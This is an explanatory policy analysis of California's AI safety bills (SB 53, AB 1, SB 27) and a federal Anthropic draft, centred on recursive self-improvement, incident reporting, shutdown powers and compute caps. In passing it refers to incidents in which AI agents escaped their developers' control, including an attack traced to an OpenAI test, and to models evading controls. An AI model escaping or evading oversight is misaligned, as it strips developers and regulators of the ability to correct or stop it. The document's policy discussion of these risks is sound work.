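To build a better model, researchers propose changes to the training method, write the code, run small experiments and decide which changes to keep. Companies already use models for parts of this work. If models did all of it, one model could design a better successor, which could design the next one faster. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Governor of California defines it as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input".

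Read literally, that definition has the same weakness as SB 53's human-oversight condition. A company could keep one employee to approve each new design, perhaps without understanding it, and argue that a human had provided input. OpenAI's threshold avoids this problem because it is based on how much faster research goes, regardless of who approves the designs. But measuring a speedup requires an agreed baseline, and a company's research might speed up because it bought more chips.

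Automated AI research doesn't fit any of the pathways in the state laws. A model that redesigns its successor on its developer's instructions hasn't given anyone a weapon, attacked a computer or committed a crime. It hasn't evaded control either, because it is doing what the company asked. There are no injuries or property losses to count, and months of research would probably not count as a "single incident".

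SB 53 does cover some of the consequences. If the successor could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer would have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. But a large developer normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of internal use only every three months. If it produced a new generation every four weeks, a pace that OpenAI's framework treats as critical, it could finish three generations between summaries, each possibly with abilities that nobody had tested for.

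The best argument for counting automated research as a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt is that it could make it impossible for a developer to test a model, find a dangerous capability and add safeguards in time. The other parts of the definition assume that developers can do this. The governor's office warns of "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development". By the time an injury triggered a report, the company might no longer understand the systems it was reporting on.

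There are good objections. The same automation could speed up medical research and work on AI safety, and the law would treat a method of work as a catastrophe without evidence that it had harmed anybody. It is also hard to say where ordinary software tools end and RSI begins, since models already write much of the code at leading developers. A duty to measure and disclose the automation answers most of these objections, because little is lost if the danger turns out to be small. A cap on automated research is harder to justify on the same evidence.

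If RSI became a catastrophic risk under SB 53's existing structure, large developers would have to include it in their frameworks and summarise their assessments of it. A company that falsely claimed people still directed its research could face a penalty. The protection for employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk would also cover a researcher worried about automation.

### The state report of November 2026

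Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on September 18, 2026. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch". Moses explains that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, two months later. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Besides baseline standards and independent testing, Governor of California lists three proposals that bear on the definitions:

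- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of RSI, and companies would have to be open about how far they had automated their research.

RSI is the only danger in this summary that is missing from SB 53. For other harms, the governor's office points to separate California laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud, privacy and workers.

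### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. The table draws on her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and on *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz's review of both bills.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | No pathway | RSI is a catastrophic risk |
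| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Also covers incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Assessments | As the company's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside scrutiny | The company describes its use of outside assessors | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
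| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The change to loss of control would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Under AB 1, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by July 21, a day after linking it to its own test. It is less clear whether the change would cover the British test of Claude Mythos 5, since the evaluators arguably never lost control of the agent.

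AB 1 would also make the definition of a critical safety incident more important. Under SB 53, an incident leads to a report that the state keeps confidential. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to contain the incident or disclose information about it. Companies would then have a stronger reason to dispute whether an event met the definition, so vague terms in it would cause more problems.

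The lower compute threshold would raise the number of covered models from about three to about eighteen, according to CSIS's May 2026 count. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product and therefore almost no revenue. It might also exempt a company with $600 million in revenue that spends only $80 million on frontier research.

In her summary, Bauer-Kahan mentions no change for several other gaps, including cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help, stolen weights that have not yet led to an injury, and harms that match no pathway, such as a conventional bombing. She also doesn't mention a residual clause or a threshold lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the Binance theft would probably remain outside the definition.

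### SB 27 and limits on computing power

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further than adding RSI to a list. It would require large developers to report monthly on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent verifiers would check the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could use for AI self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

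A cap on the share of a company's chips used for automated research would let the number used grow as the company bought more. With a 20 percent limit, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this research. If it bought another 100,000, the limit would rise to 40,000, and the company could speed up the research without breaking the rule. Mowshowitz describes further powers that could prevent this, including speed limits and absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. The bill would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

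Like AB 1, SB 27 has provisions on what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. But a limit on computing power doesn't need a casualty figure, because officials can count chips before anyone is hurt. Classifying what the chips do is harder. Verifiers would have to decide how to treat an agent that uses the same code to improve both a training program and a customer's software.

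SB 27 would also give the state's emergency office more discretion than SB 53 does, though the quarterly adjustments would again change only numbers. The office could tighten a cap on automated research but, according to these accounts of the bill, could not add a cap on mass surveillance.

### Support and doubts

Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsors both bills. One lawmaker, quoted in Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026), said the state must ensure "that humans remain in control of AI—not the other way around". Mowshowitz supports both bills, but wrote that a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Anyone who expects it to take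 longer has less reason to accept the risk of officials misapplying the law.

Some employees of the companies concerned also support the bills. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backed both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them, though neither was speaking for their employer. Another researcher, who writes as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's fractional cap on computing power.

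Mowshowitz expects critics to complain that the rules protect the leading laboratories from competition, and answers that those laboratories would bear the burden. He is probably right about SB 27, since its cap would apply to five companies and help a sixth compete with them. His answer is weaker for AB 1, because some of its duties apply to every frontier developer and the lower threshold covers smaller ones.

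California may also struggle to enforce limits on research that companies carry out in data centres outside the state. Moses expects the federal government to resist binding safety requirements, noting that the US Department of Justice has a task force that litigates against state AI laws, including California's.

### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace the state lists or leave them in place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, reuses much of the state definition. Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026.

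Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each laboratory and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

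The figures match California's and are far lower than those in Anthropic's 2023 policy. But according to this account, the list of dangers is shorter than California's. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped with the nerve-agent attack described earlier would not be covered. It also omits automated research and theft or murder by an unsupervised model.

The threshold also has a different function in Anthropic's draft. SB 53 uses it to determine which risks a company must plan for, whereas the draft uses it to limit when the government may intervene. The word "imminent" limits intervention further. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen creates a serious risk on release, but the company could argue that nothing was imminent because the attack might come a year later.

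Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". One point in the draft's favour is that the federal government has no general power to block a dangerous model today, since President Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary access. Hashim (2026) replied in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar protests from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

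The draft would override some state AI laws, which is part of the dispute. If those included California's frontier rules, the state could no longer enforce its longer list, and AB 1's provision on RSI would have no effect even if it passed. Newsom has instead asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

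### How fast and how far the revision goes

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 less than five months after the Hugging Face attack and about fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, which is quick for a legislature. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move fast on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, and that the session begins in earnest on January 4.

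But California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, as Moses points out. On that timetable AB 1 would apply from January 2028, nearly eighteen months after the attack. An urgency clause would make it take effect sooner but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047's final votes would have met that threshold in the Senate, where 30 of 40 members supported it, but not in the Assembly, where 48 of 80 did and 54 would have been needed.

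The new category, automated research, also comes from company policies, since those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all covered it by the end of 2024. State legislators left it out when they listed the other dangers those companies tested for, and AB 1 would now add it. The sponsors have revisited the rules on incidents, deadlines and the size of model covered much more thoroughly than the choice of dangers.

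A practical reason for this is that the summer's incidents gave lawmakers fresh evidence about agents escaping control, and companies have measures of automated research that a statute can refer to. There are also measures of manipulation, which is on the EU's compulsory list. Yet AB 1, as Bauer-Kahan describes it, would require developers to assess whether their models could design their own successors, but would still not require them to assess whether the models could manipulate voters.
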